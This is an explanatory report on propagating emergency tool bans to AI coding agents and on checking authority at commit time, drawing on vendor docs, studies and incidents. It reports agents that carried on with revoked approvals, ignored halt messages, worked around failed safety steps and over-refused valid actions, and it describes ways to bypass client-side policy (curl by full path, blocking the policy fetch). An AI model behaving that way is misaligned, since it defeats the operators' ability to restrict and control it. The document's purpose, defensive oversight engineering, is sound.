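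Anthropic enforces only one part of the console's policy in Cowork, even though Cowork is part of the Claude Desktop app and runs on Claude Code, so an administrator could reasonably expect the same policy to cover it. Anthropic applies the console's lists of approved and blocked plugin marketplaces when a user adds a marketplace through its website or Cowork's settings. Those lists would not stop an agent from calling a tool it already has.

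A company can run its own server, called a Claude apps gateway, to supply settings to developers who use Claude through a cloud provider. At startup, Claude Code waits for the gateway's policy and normally exits if the fetch fails, which is stricter than its behavior with Anthropic's own service. The hourly refresh afterwards is no stricter than with Anthropic's service, because a session that cannot reach the gateway keeps running.

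Anthropic recommends that companies with a mix of login types use server-managed settings together with a device policy or file. Many developers on Windows run Linux inside it through a feature called WSL. By default, Claude Code inside WSL reads only the Linux policy file, so a rule in the Windows registry does not reach it.

### A ban saved at noon

Suppose the travel company's developers use Claude Code, and some of their sessions can call the leaking booking lookup. The company has already decided on a ban and checked it, and an Owner saves it in the console at 12:00. Nobody has changed the default settings.

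A developer starts a new Claude Code session at 12:01 on a machine with a stored policy. The session opens under the old rules and receives the ban when the background fetch finishes. If the developer types the first request by hand, the ban will probably arrive before the agent calls any tool. If the fetch fails, the old rules stay in force until a later fetch succeeds, perhaps at 13:01.

Another developer's session is already running and last requested the policy at 11:50. It requests it again at 12:50 and then starts refusing the lookup. If the 12:50 request fails, the refusals might not start until 13:50, since Anthropic publishes no faster schedule for retries.

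A developer closes a laptop at 11:55 with a session still open. The agent cannot work offline because it cannot reach the model, but when the laptop reconnects, the session can resume work before its next policy request. Anthropic does not say whether the hourly timer keeps running during sleep, so the developer's company should allow for up to an hour of work under the old rules. Quitting and restarting Claude Code would shorten that to the time one fetch takes.

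The company's build system starts an automated job at 12:05 with a Console API key. The ban won't reach this job or later jobs that use the key. If the company switches to a login token from its Enterprise organisation, each job will fetch the policy. But build systems often run each job in a fresh container with no stored copy, so the session opens before the rules arrive. This delay matters more than it does for a developer at a keyboard, because the job starts with its instructions and might call the lookup within seconds.

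The company can close this gap by building a settings file with `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` into the container. Each job then waits at startup for the current policy and exits if it can't get it. This doesn't help a job already running at noon. If it started at 11:55 and lasts 40 minutes, it finishes before its first hourly request.

A developer has asked Claude Code to work in a cloud session, which runs in an environment that Anthropic hosts. A new session fetches the ban at startup, and a running one should receive it by 13:00. If the company had sent the ban only through its device-management software, neither would have received it, because a cloud session cannot read a policy on the developer's laptop. On November 4, Anthropic changed cloud sessions so that a ban that identifies an MCP server by its web address also blocks connectors, the tools a user has linked to a Claude account,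 if the session knows the connector's own address. Otherwise the administrator has to ban the connector by name.

| Case | When the ban applies by default | What preparation could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Probably seconds after it starts | Before its first action |
| Running session | 12:50 in the example, 13:00 at the latest if the request succeeds | Almost at once, with a file that Claude Code reloads |
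| Offline laptop | Up to about an hour after it reconnects | At startup, if the developer restarts Claude Code |
| Build job with a Console key | Never | Before its first action |
| Cloud session | At startup, or by 13:00 if already running | Anthropic publishes no faster route |

A policy file can change running sessions quickly only if the company can write files to its machines immediately and has already configured Claude Code to combine its policy sources. Without that configuration, Claude Code would ignore the file and use the server-managed settings.

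Faster polling doesn't help with sessions that never fetch the policy. Suppose the company has 500 sessions, of which 400 sign in directly, 60 are build jobs with Console keys and 40 go through Amazon Bedrock. Only the 400 direct sessions fetch the policy. Half of them have the ban at 12:30, which is 40% of the fleet, and all of them have it by 13:00, which is 80%. Polling every minute would reach 80% by 12:01, but the other 100 sessions could still call the tool.

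Anthropic's instructions for confirming a policy change cover one machine at a time. A developer can run `/permissions` to list the rules in force, or `claude doctor` to see whether the last fetch worked, failed or didn't happen. The audit log records who changed the policy and what they changed. The company has to gather the results from each machine to learn how many of its 500 sessions have the ban.

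### Why a determined user can avoid the ban

Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Claude Code enforces the rules on the developer's computer, and if the developer's company does not manage that computer, the developer can bypass them without administrator rights. The settings apply only to Claude Code, so using another program that calls the same model is enough to avoid them.

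The agent itself could also interfere with the server-managed settings. Since October 30, Claude's file tools have had to ask permission before editing the local copy. The next successful fetch would overwrite any such edit. For Team and Enterprise logins, Claude Code has also refused to use a stored copy it cannot verify since the October 31 release.

For stronger enforcement, Anthropic recommends device-management software, because the operating system can then prevent ordinary users from changing the policy. A developer with administrator rights can still edit it, so the software may need to restore the policy on a schedule. Anthropic also offers Tenant Restrictions, a network control that limits which organisations' credentials people can use from their company's network. This would prevent a developer from switching to a personal API key on that network.

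If a company blocks Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, the agent may still reach the same pages with `curl`, a command-line program. A rule that blocks the plain `curl` command misses the same program called by its full path. Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, can enforce a list of permitted network addresses through the operating system, so the restriction applies however the agent writes the command.

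The travel company's own gateway would also stop lookups from the build jobs and Bedrock sessions that Anthropic's settings don't reach, as long as those lookups go through the gateway to the booking system.

### OpenAI Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar system. On a Business or Enterprise plan, administrators write requirements online, and Codex fetches them when a user signs in with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* states that saved requirements "apply immediately for matching users". But according to the same documentation, Codex contacts the server only if it has no valid stored copy. A user who starts Codex a minute after a change may therefore still get the old rules.

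OpenAI's documentation doesn't give a lifetime for the stored copy, but Codex is open-source and its change history does. According to *Commit graph* (2026), a mirror of that history, the developers set the lifetime to 30 minutes in February 2026 and added a background job that refreshes the copy every five minutes. If Codex last stored its requirements at 11:45 and then closed, a session started at 12:01 would use the old copy. The background job should replace it within about five minutes. Neither the documentation nor the description of that change specifies whether a running session then follows the new rules.

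According to the documentation, if Codex's stored copy expires and Codex cannot fetch another, it continues without the managed requirements. This is the opposite of a lease, whose expiry takes a permission away from the agent. A person who could block the policy request while leaving the connection to the model open would be free of the restrictions in half an hour. OpenAI's developers changed the command-line version in February to fail closed, and planned to extend the change to other versions later. The documentation does not mention this difference between versions, so a company should test the one it uses.

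Codex combines its policy sources more readily than Claude Code does. If the online requirements leave a setting blank, a policy on the device can fill it. An emergency rule sent through device-management software would therefore usually work, unless the online requirements already contained the same setting. On a Mac, the command-line version of Codex reads a changed device policy only at its next launch.

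Banning one MCP server takes more preparation in Codex. The requirements can include a list of approved servers, and Codex then disables any server not on it. A company that already has a list can remove the booking server from it, but a company without one would have to list every other server its developers need. Administrators can forbid particular shell commands directly.

If a user belongs to several groups with their own requirements, Codex applies the requirements of only the first matching group. A ban added to one group's policy could therefore miss a developer who also matches an earlier group.

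Like Anthropic, OpenAI does not try to stop a determined user from getting around its rules. Codex signs its stored requirements to catch simple tampering, but *Commit graph* records a developer's view that stopping determined users is "outside of our threat model", because anyone could build a version of Codex without the checks.

### GitHub Copilot and management consoles

According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, Copilot's command-line agent and the VS Code editor apply a change within about an hour, or immediately if the user restarts the program or signs in again. Copilot clients also check every hour for policies from device-management software, without a restart, but developers must restart them to load a changed settings file.

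When a client starts without a network connection, it loads the settings stored on the machine. The controls therefore apply before the user signs in and stay in force when someone switches accounts. This avoids a problem Claude Code has with other organisations' keys. In July, GitHub (2026) added delivery through device-management software so that settings apply however a developer signs in. GitHub doesn't describe what happens on a machine that has never received the settings and cannot reach the server.

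According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's cloud agent picks up a change when it is next assigned a task. A task assigned just before the change would apparently continue under the old settings until it ended, and GitHub gives no maximum for how long that could take. The desktop app loads a company's existing settings when the developer next signs in or restarts it.

An administrator also has to check which Copilot products a rule covers. GitHub notes that some policies do not apply everywhere, and that the desktop app and the command-line agent have separate access policies, so blocking one leaves the other available.

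Anthropic has a separate management console for companies that run Claude Desktop with a model from another cloud provider. According to Anthropic, administrators choose settings for each group, and the app downloads them after a user signs in. Anthropic's introduction to the console doesn't specify how often the app checks for later changes.

| Product and route | Effect on a running session | Start without access to the policy service |
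|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, server-managed | Most changes within an hour | Uses the stored policy, or none on a new machine; can refuse to start |
| Claude Code, Claude apps gateway | Hourly refresh | Normally refuses to start |
| Codex, online requirements | No figure published | Uses a valid stored copy; otherwise continues without one, or fails closed in the newer command-line version |
| Codex, device policy on a Mac | Waits for the next launch | Reads the policy on the device |
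| Copilot command-line agent and VS Code, server-managed | Within about an hour | Uses the stored settings |
| Copilot cloud agent | Waits for the next task | Not described |
| Anthropic's console for Claude Desktop | No figure published | Not described |

None of these makers promises that a ban sent through its online service will reach running sessions within minutes. The usual published figure is an hour, and it applies only to connected machines that fetch the policy. The makers also do not publish how long changes took in practice, so a company cannot tell from the documentation how many sessions do not receive a change within an hour.

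## Applying a new rule to tasks already under way

An agent can load a new rule and still carry on with work it planned under the old one. When the travel company's ban on the booking lookup takes effect, one agent may have just decided to look up a booking, another may hold a supervisor's approval for an export, and a third may have handed a batch of lookups to a subagent. Each model's context may also still contain an instruction to use the tool. Replacing the policy changes none of this, so the system has to check each action against the new policy before the action takes effect.

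### The gap between checking and acting

Software normally checks a permission before acting on it. If the permission changes in between, the action goes ahead based on an outdated check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The gap lasts until the commit point, after which the system can no longer withhold the action.

The average number of actions caught in the gap when a rule changes is:

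**actions in the gap = actions per hour × average gap in hours**

The travel company's 4,000 agents make about 40,000 lookups an hour. If each lookup runs half a second after its check, about six will have passed the check but not yet run when the ban arrives. Suppose supervisors also approve 120 exports an hour, and each export waits ten minutes before it starts. Twenty approved exports will then be waiting when the ban arrives, and each may read hundreds of bookings. Human approvals are the bigger risk here because people often give them long before the work starts.

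*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared relying on the authority recorded at the start of a session with checking it again just before each action, using scripted file, upload, database and payment tasks. In 112 cases, the authority for an action changed after the session began, for example because it expired, someone revoked it, or the service that vouched for it went offline. The first method rejected none of the 112 outdated actions, and the second rejected all of them. The tests ran on one machine, so they don't measure how fast a revocation spreads through a large system.

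Products in use have had this flaw. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, 13 about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and two each about the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. In five of the 17, an approval stayed in effect after a change, and one of these cases closely resembles an emergency restriction. OpenClaw had queued an action for another machine, the policy became stricter, and the machine carried out the action anyway. After the fix, OpenClaw checks the policy when it delivers the queued action, but there is still a short gap before the machine acts.

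In the other 12 advisories, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. One installation dialog hid part of the command it asked the user to accept, and one approved file transfer could run on a different machine. So an operator reviewing old approvals after a rule change can't assume that each record describes everything the product will do. The advisories were selected, so they don't show how common such flaws are.

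Many companies build agents on frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop, the tool calls and the approval step. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature and the software kit of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, both run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or the state of the outside world. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision when the tool runs and ties it to the exact arguments.

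In tests on LangChain, the owner changed the approval or the resource while an agent's request was waiting. All 28 writes at that stage went through without authority. The model could not have prevented them because LangChain did not run it again between the change and the write. Adding a check before each write blocked all 28.

### Telling the agent that the rule has changed

When the model does get another turn, a notice may help. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a factual notice along with a tool's result, and some had a tool for querying the current status. With two alterations per task, each model had 36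 runs in each of these three setups.

The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized action:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

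Fable's totals are smaller because they exclude the runs that Anthropic's service refused. Across the whole study, the service refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under a cybersecurity category that also covers harmless security work.

Without a signal, every model usually completed the task and broke the rule. In 14 of each model's 36 runs, the agent could have discovered the change with tools it already had, but GPT still broke the rule in eight of those runs and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. An operator should therefore send a notice instead of waiting for agents to check.

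Even a prompt notice can arrive after the agent has sent the final write. This happened in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, because the agent had issued the final write together with the preparatory step.

Older models were much worse at stopping when told to. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents run a routine health check on a server and sent a halt message after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 further commands on average. No agent mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, and all 20 acknowledged it but carried on when it appeared in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs.

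Santos-Grueiro's notices also arrived with a tool's result, yet the three strongest models nearly always followed them. Those models are newer, and their instructions had stated the authorization rule in advance. Either difference could explain the result, and neither experiment separates them, so an operator should use a current model and state the rule before the task begins. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on websites and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions after the user changed the request.

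Stopping an agent with code is more dependable than relying on the model to obey either kind of message. Munirathinam also tested software that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt message appeared. The software stopped all 120 runs across six models, while only 23% of runs stopped when the same task depended on the model to comply.

Warnings can also make an agent too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the agent learned whether its information was still valid but had no way to recheck it. GPT took only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also refused all 54 valid ones.

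Task-completion figures will not reveal these failures. On three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's permission just before the first change to the account. Four of the models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database. The travel company could likewise record a normal number of completed tasks for the day while its agents ignored the ban.

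### Checking authority at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, puts the decisive check in the service that makes the lasting change. For example, an owner might approve a software deployment that an agent is preparing and then withdraw the approval. A service that checks only the files, the destination and the specification would still deploy the software, because none of those have changed.

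Under commit-time authorization, the service requires five things at the moment it acts:

- A live grant: the owner has approved this action and has not withdrawn the approval.
- Current premises: the facts behind the approval, such as the version of a file, still hold.
- Completed dependencies: every step that had to come first has finished.
- A matching request: the action and its target are exactly those the owner approved.
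- An eligible path: nobody has cancelled the task or branch that is making the request.

The deployment fails the first requirement, so the service refuses it even if the other four hold.

All five items must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A service that checks each item separately would find that approval 3 is live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

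The service must also check and act in one indivisible operation, such as a single database transaction. Santos-Grueiro made 12 unauthorized attempts on three small test systems. A separate check of the resource just before the write still let nine through, including all three in which authority disappeared after the check. Making the check part of the write blocked all 12, while all 12 authorized attempts still succeeded.

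The coding tests applied this to a longer job, in which agents running on OpenHands fixed two old bugs in a software library, tested the result and published it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice, for 12 runs under each condition. When the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production, a service that did not check the grant applied all 12 revoked writes, and the code passed its tests every time. A service that checked the grant as it published applied none of the revoked writes and all 12 writes in the runs without a revocation.

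Compared with a simpler authorization check that used the same services, Santos-Grueiro's checking software, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check on average, and less than a millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. A company with no such check would have to add the whole path, but even 57 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to choose its next step.

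If different companies run the approval service and the service that acts, the two services cannot share a transaction. The approval service can instead issue a reservation, which permits one exact action once within a short time. If the owner revokes the approval, a reservation already issued stays valid until it expires. In one test with 16 simultaneous workers on separate targets, at least 99.69% of actions finished within a reservation limit of 300 milliseconds. An operator whose network is about as fast as the one tested can therefore keep the delay before a revocation takes full effect well under a second.

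The method requires the operator to trust the service that acts, the code that gathers the evidence, the systems that record approvals and versions, and CommitGate itself, but not the agent, its prompt or the text it reads. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where a trusted component is dishonest or compromised, the policy's author forgot to list a fact, or an action bypasses the protected service. The method also doesn't ensure that the agent will finish its task, and it cannot recall information that has already been sent out.

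That last exclusion matters for the leaking lookup because a lookup doesn't change anything in the booking system. The booking system has to make the check when it releases a record to the agent. After that, only a check on outgoing messages can prevent the leak.

### Why a blocked action does not become a permitted one

Refusing an outdated action prevents harm, but the customer still needs an answer. *Deny Without Disabling* tested agents on policy changes, half of which banned a permitted action and half of which permitted a banned one. Agents that used a stored policy took the newly banned actions and failed to take the newly permitted ones.

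| Method | Forbidden actions, of 240 cases | Permitted actions completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the stored policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the policy before proposing an action | 1 | 120 |
| Reread, then check the proposal's version | 0 | 83 |
| Check a proposal made under the old policy | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with one chance to repair the proposal | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of cases in which software blocked every outdated proposal. In one version of the test, the software also reported the error to the agent and allowed one retry. About 79% of the resulting proposals were valid in form, but the software rejected them all because none correctly linked the action to both the current policy version and the record of where its information came from. Agents that reread the policy before planning completed all 120 permitted actions in this set too.

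The extra version check in the third row removed the one remaining violation but led to 37 fewer permitted actions. That may be worthwhile to prevent a passport leak, but probably isn't for a minor rule. These tests used models at least a generation old, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and current models may repair their proposals better.

Ma and colleagues found that guidance after a refusal helped some models considerably. They made a safety step fail, such as scanning a file before upload, and blocked any upload attempted without it. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when the software also pointed it to a permitted way to meet the requirement. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

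An agent that gets no guidance may look for a workaround. In the same study, an agent running Qwen Plus with nothing to block it continued without the required protection in 75% of the runs in which the safety step failed. A model can mistake a banned tool for a broken one, so the refusal message should state that the ban is deliberate. The agent software described in *Agentao* (2026) returns an explicit result for every denied or cancelled call, with an instruction not to attempt the same thing by other means.

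The operator can also name a fallback in advance. The release instructions in the OpenHands tests told agents to publish to a separately approved staging area if they lost permission for production. After the protected service refused them, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The travel company's refusal message could read, "Booking lookup is suspended. Pass this customer to staff."

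### Letting work finish, pausing, cancelling and undoing

A ban on one tool leaves most tasks able to continue without it. For tasks that depend on the tool, the operator has four choices:

| Choice | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Let the task finish | Stopping now would do more harm than the remaining steps | A long task keeps its old behaviour for hours or weeks |
| Pause before the next step | The task can wait and a person can soon decide | Parallel actions may go ahead, and a resumed task may repeat a step |
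| Cancel | Each further step risks serious harm | An action already sent may still take effect |
| Roll back | Completed steps have a dependable reverse | Undoing is a new action and can fail |

*Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) recommends letting running tasks finish under the old version as the default for ordinary software updates. Van Dongen and Guardiani's company, Restate, sells software that does this. In their example, a fraud-detection agent rates a transaction 8 out of 10. An update then changes the scale to 0 to 100, and when the model rereads its history, it takes the 8 as a score out of 100 and lets the suspicious transaction through.

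But some agents wait weeks for a human approval. Van Dongen and Guardiani make an exception for critical faults. The operator can impose an emergency restriction without changing the agent's version by leaving the instructions and tool descriptions as they were and having the service check the current policy on every call.

Whether to cancel a running task or let it finish depends on the work it has left. Suppose the export of bookings has 15 minutes left, reads 20 bookings a minute, and receives a stranger's passport details once in every hundred lookups. Letting it finish would add about three more strangers' details to the file. The company should cancel it, because the export can simply be rerun the next day. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight and needs one more minute to book the new one should finish, as long as the booking doesn't use the tool that leaks passport details.

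Pausing an agent for approval may not stop other actions it is running in parallel. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch that had asked for approval. If the agent had started another action in parallel, that action took effect while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangChain's LangGraph framework, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, but none of the 331 unrelated actions scheduled for later steps did.

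Live models sometimes trigger this problem. On three tasks Khan chose because they tend to trigger it, an action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from 0% for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the two models tested mostly made changes one at a time. Sending every action through an outside gate eliminated all 215 escapes. In a separate test, the gate added about a millisecond per write.

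Resuming a paused task can also cause damage. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so it repeats any action the step took before the pause. If the travel company's agent charged a card and then asked for approval within the same step, the customer would pay twice. Three of the other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work.

**Cancelling.** In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one setup in which a tool's action took effect after the software had reported it cancelled. Joshi saw the same in his own agent software (*Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026). When he pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the software immediately reported it as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and had its full effect.

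Standards and products differ in what they guarantee about stopping a task. According to *Airlock* (2026), the CrewAI framework has no stop command, only limits on time and repetitions. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that switching off the model does not stop the program around it or the calls already made.

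The operator should therefore block the action at the service before canceling the agents. Otherwise, a retry or another agent could restart the same work before the block is in place. For any call that was in progress, Joshi recommends telling the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the action.

Many frameworks can roll an agent back to a saved checkpoint, but this restores only the agent's own state. It doesn't undo e-mails the agent has sent or flights it has cancelled since the checkpoint, and the agent loses its record of them. *Airlock* notes that replaying a CrewAI run from a saved point runs every later task again, so a careless rollback may repeat the harm.

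Undoing a task's real-world effects takes a separate action for each one, usually starting with the latest. The operator must confirm that the new rule still allows those actions. A ban on every booking tool, for example, would also prevent the agent from using those tools to cancel bookings it had already made.

Some half-finished states are much worse than others, and the order of steps determines which ones can occur. An agent that books the new flight before it cancels the old one may leave the customer with two flights if it stops between the two steps. The company then pays for a cancellation, but the customer can still travel. The company can also mark such pairs of steps in advance, so that the agent pauses only after completing both. It should limit how long the pause can be delayed, since an airline's server may never reply.

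### Subagents, queues and old approvals

Stopping an agent should also stop the helpers it started. According to Joshi, after a stop, no new tool call or model request must begin, open approval requests must disappear from the screen, and every helper must stop and report who stopped it. If an old approval request stays on the screen, someone may click "Allow" after the stop and start the action. *Agentao*'s software passes a cancellation on to background subagents and to tools that support cancellation.

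Parent agents are also unreliable at relaying new rules to their subagents. *Deny Without Disabling* tracked a statement about permission through groups of agents that passed work to one another. In 676 of 840 groups, at least one agent misreported either the permission or how much authority was behind it, even though the instructions explained how to fill in each field. Each subagent should therefore get the policy from the policy server rather than from its parent's summary.

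An operator's order to stop can be delayed if it waits in a queue behind ordinary messages, because the agent reads those first. Joshi suggests a separate kind of stop request that skips the queue. He also warns that an agent program may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and resume the work when it restarts. A job already in a queue still needs its own policy check when it runs, as the OpenClaw case shows.

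A standing approval may also override the new ban, for example if a user once clicked "always allow" for the lookup tool. Joshi lists this among the faults to test for and recommends that software decide what to refuse before it considers any permission. His own program did not yet do so in every case.

The simplest way to handle one-time approvals is to cancel all of them when the policy changes. Supervisors at the travel company would then have to review 20 pending exports again, which would take a few minutes. But a company with thousands of pending approvals would overwhelm its reviewers, who might start approving requests without reading them.

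*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a more selective method. The software records which facts and permissions each approval depends on, and when one of these changes, it cancels only the approvals that depend on it. If a customer moves one passenger's flight to Saturday, the approval for the other passenger's flight stays valid. If the new fare is $120 and the customer had set a limit of $100, the software asks only about that limit. In tests with three models on airline and retail tasks, the method made agents' actions safer than existing safeguards did, and the agents still completed most tasks.

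Wang and colleagues designed their method for customers who change their minds, but its dependency records could also show which approvals involve a banned tool. But developers have to list the dependencies in advance, and an incomplete list would leave some old approvals in force. In an emergency, a company without such records should cancel every approval that could lead to the banned action and accept some unnecessary reviews.

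An old rule can also remain in use after the task ends. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and a note such as "look up the booking first" would lead an agent to repeat the banned step the next day. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models in 18 simulated workplaces whose rules and layouts changed without notice. After the first task that a change affected, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the required updates. Agents should handle an announced ban better than a silent change, but the travel company should still search their saved notes for mentions of the lookup tool and correct them. Until it does, agents will keep proposing the lookup and the booking system will have to keep refusing it.

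## Running old and new versions side by side

A ban on the booking lookup works only on agents whose software can read it. Agents in one fleet often run different software versions, because some sessions stay open for weeks and some laptops miss updates. They may also use different models and hold different policies. If the travel company has three software versions, two models and two policies in use at once, an agent could be running any of 12 combinations, and the company has probably tested its new rule on only one or two of them.

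### How a correct rule can fail on an older version

The table shows three rules that work on the current software and fail on an older release:

| New rule | What the older software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new setting removes passport numbers from lookup results | Ignores a setting it does not know | The agent still receives passport numbers but reports that it has loaded the policy |
| A limit of 0 lookups an hour, meaning none | Misreads 0 as "no limit" | The agent can make any number of lookups |
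| A list of banned tools where there used to be a single name | Crashes while reading the list | The agent stops, or restarts without a policy |

The operator will probably notice a crash within minutes. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows PCs around the world because it had a different number of fields than the company's software expected. The other two faults are harder to find because the agent keeps working and confirms the update.

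Models differ too, so a rule written for one may make another perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026, because staff found Claude Opus 4.7 too wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and it also applied to people using the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic now tells its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for.

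The tools also change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 515 MCP servers with 9,273 past versions, or about 18 each. If a new version of the booking server renames the lookup tool, a ban on the old name no longer matches anything.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician left old software on one server, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

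Knight's order router filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the stock markets. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag therefore started the new function on an updated server and Power Peg on an old one.

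Power Peg no longer worked properly either. It originally stopped sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, with losses averaging about $10 million a minute.

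While looking for the cause, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders continued to arrive, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if nothing still in use depends on the new one. Knight needed to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the router, but it had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect.

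From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC concluded that a written requirement for a simple second check could have prevented the failure. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

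Knight had updated 87.5% of its servers before trading began. The travel company could make the same mistake by reusing a policy setting. If "mode 2" once meant "skip the supervisor's approval" and the company reuses it to mean "no booking lookups", an agent on old software would respond to the emergency restriction by skipping the supervisor's approval. A new rule should have a name that no earlier version has used.

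### Claude's misrouted requests

Version differences can also arise on a vendor's own servers. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

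The bug began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Some users had the problem repeatedly because the routing was "sticky": once a server had answered someone's request, the same server was likely to answer the next ones. The effect is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose each of the travel company's 4,000 agents makes 100 requests and 0.8% of them reach a faulty server. That is 3,200 requests in either case, but they fall on very different numbers of agents:

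| Routing | Agents affected | Faulty requests per affected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each request goes to a random server | About 2,200 | Between one and two on average |
| Each agent always returns to the same server | 32 | 100 |

If one copy of the company's gateway has missed the ban, sticky routing could let a few agents make every lookup they try, while an engineer testing from a single laptop might see only refusals. The engineer should therefore test each copy directly.

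Uneven faults also take longer to diagnose. During Anthropic's 2025 incident, users' reports contradicted one another because many people still had normal service. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident notice, announced that staff had identified the causes and deployed mitigations.

In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. One was a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated display change hid this bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested external builds. The company has since decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version.

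### How many installed agents are out of date

Researchers outside a company can usually count only the agents they can reach over the internet. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, is convenient to study because its developer renamed it twice within days, and each copy's control panel shows the name Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw, which gives a rough idea of the copy's age. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* dates the change to Moltbot to January 27, 2026, and to OpenClaw to January 30.

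Several security firms scanned the internet for these panels. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reports a search by Hunt.io. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a critical review of SecurityScorecard's work, includes the results of that firm's search. Cruz, of Bitsight, scanned daily for almost two weeks.

| Scan | How the researchers drew the sample | Share under an earlier name |
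|---|---|---|
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, published February 3 | 17,470 panels on any port, found by the title of the web page | 91.2% |
| SecurityScorecard, published February 9 | 40,214 installations, found by page icons, certificates and domain names | 78.0% |
| Cruz, January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 installations, found by scanning the default port daily | Not given |

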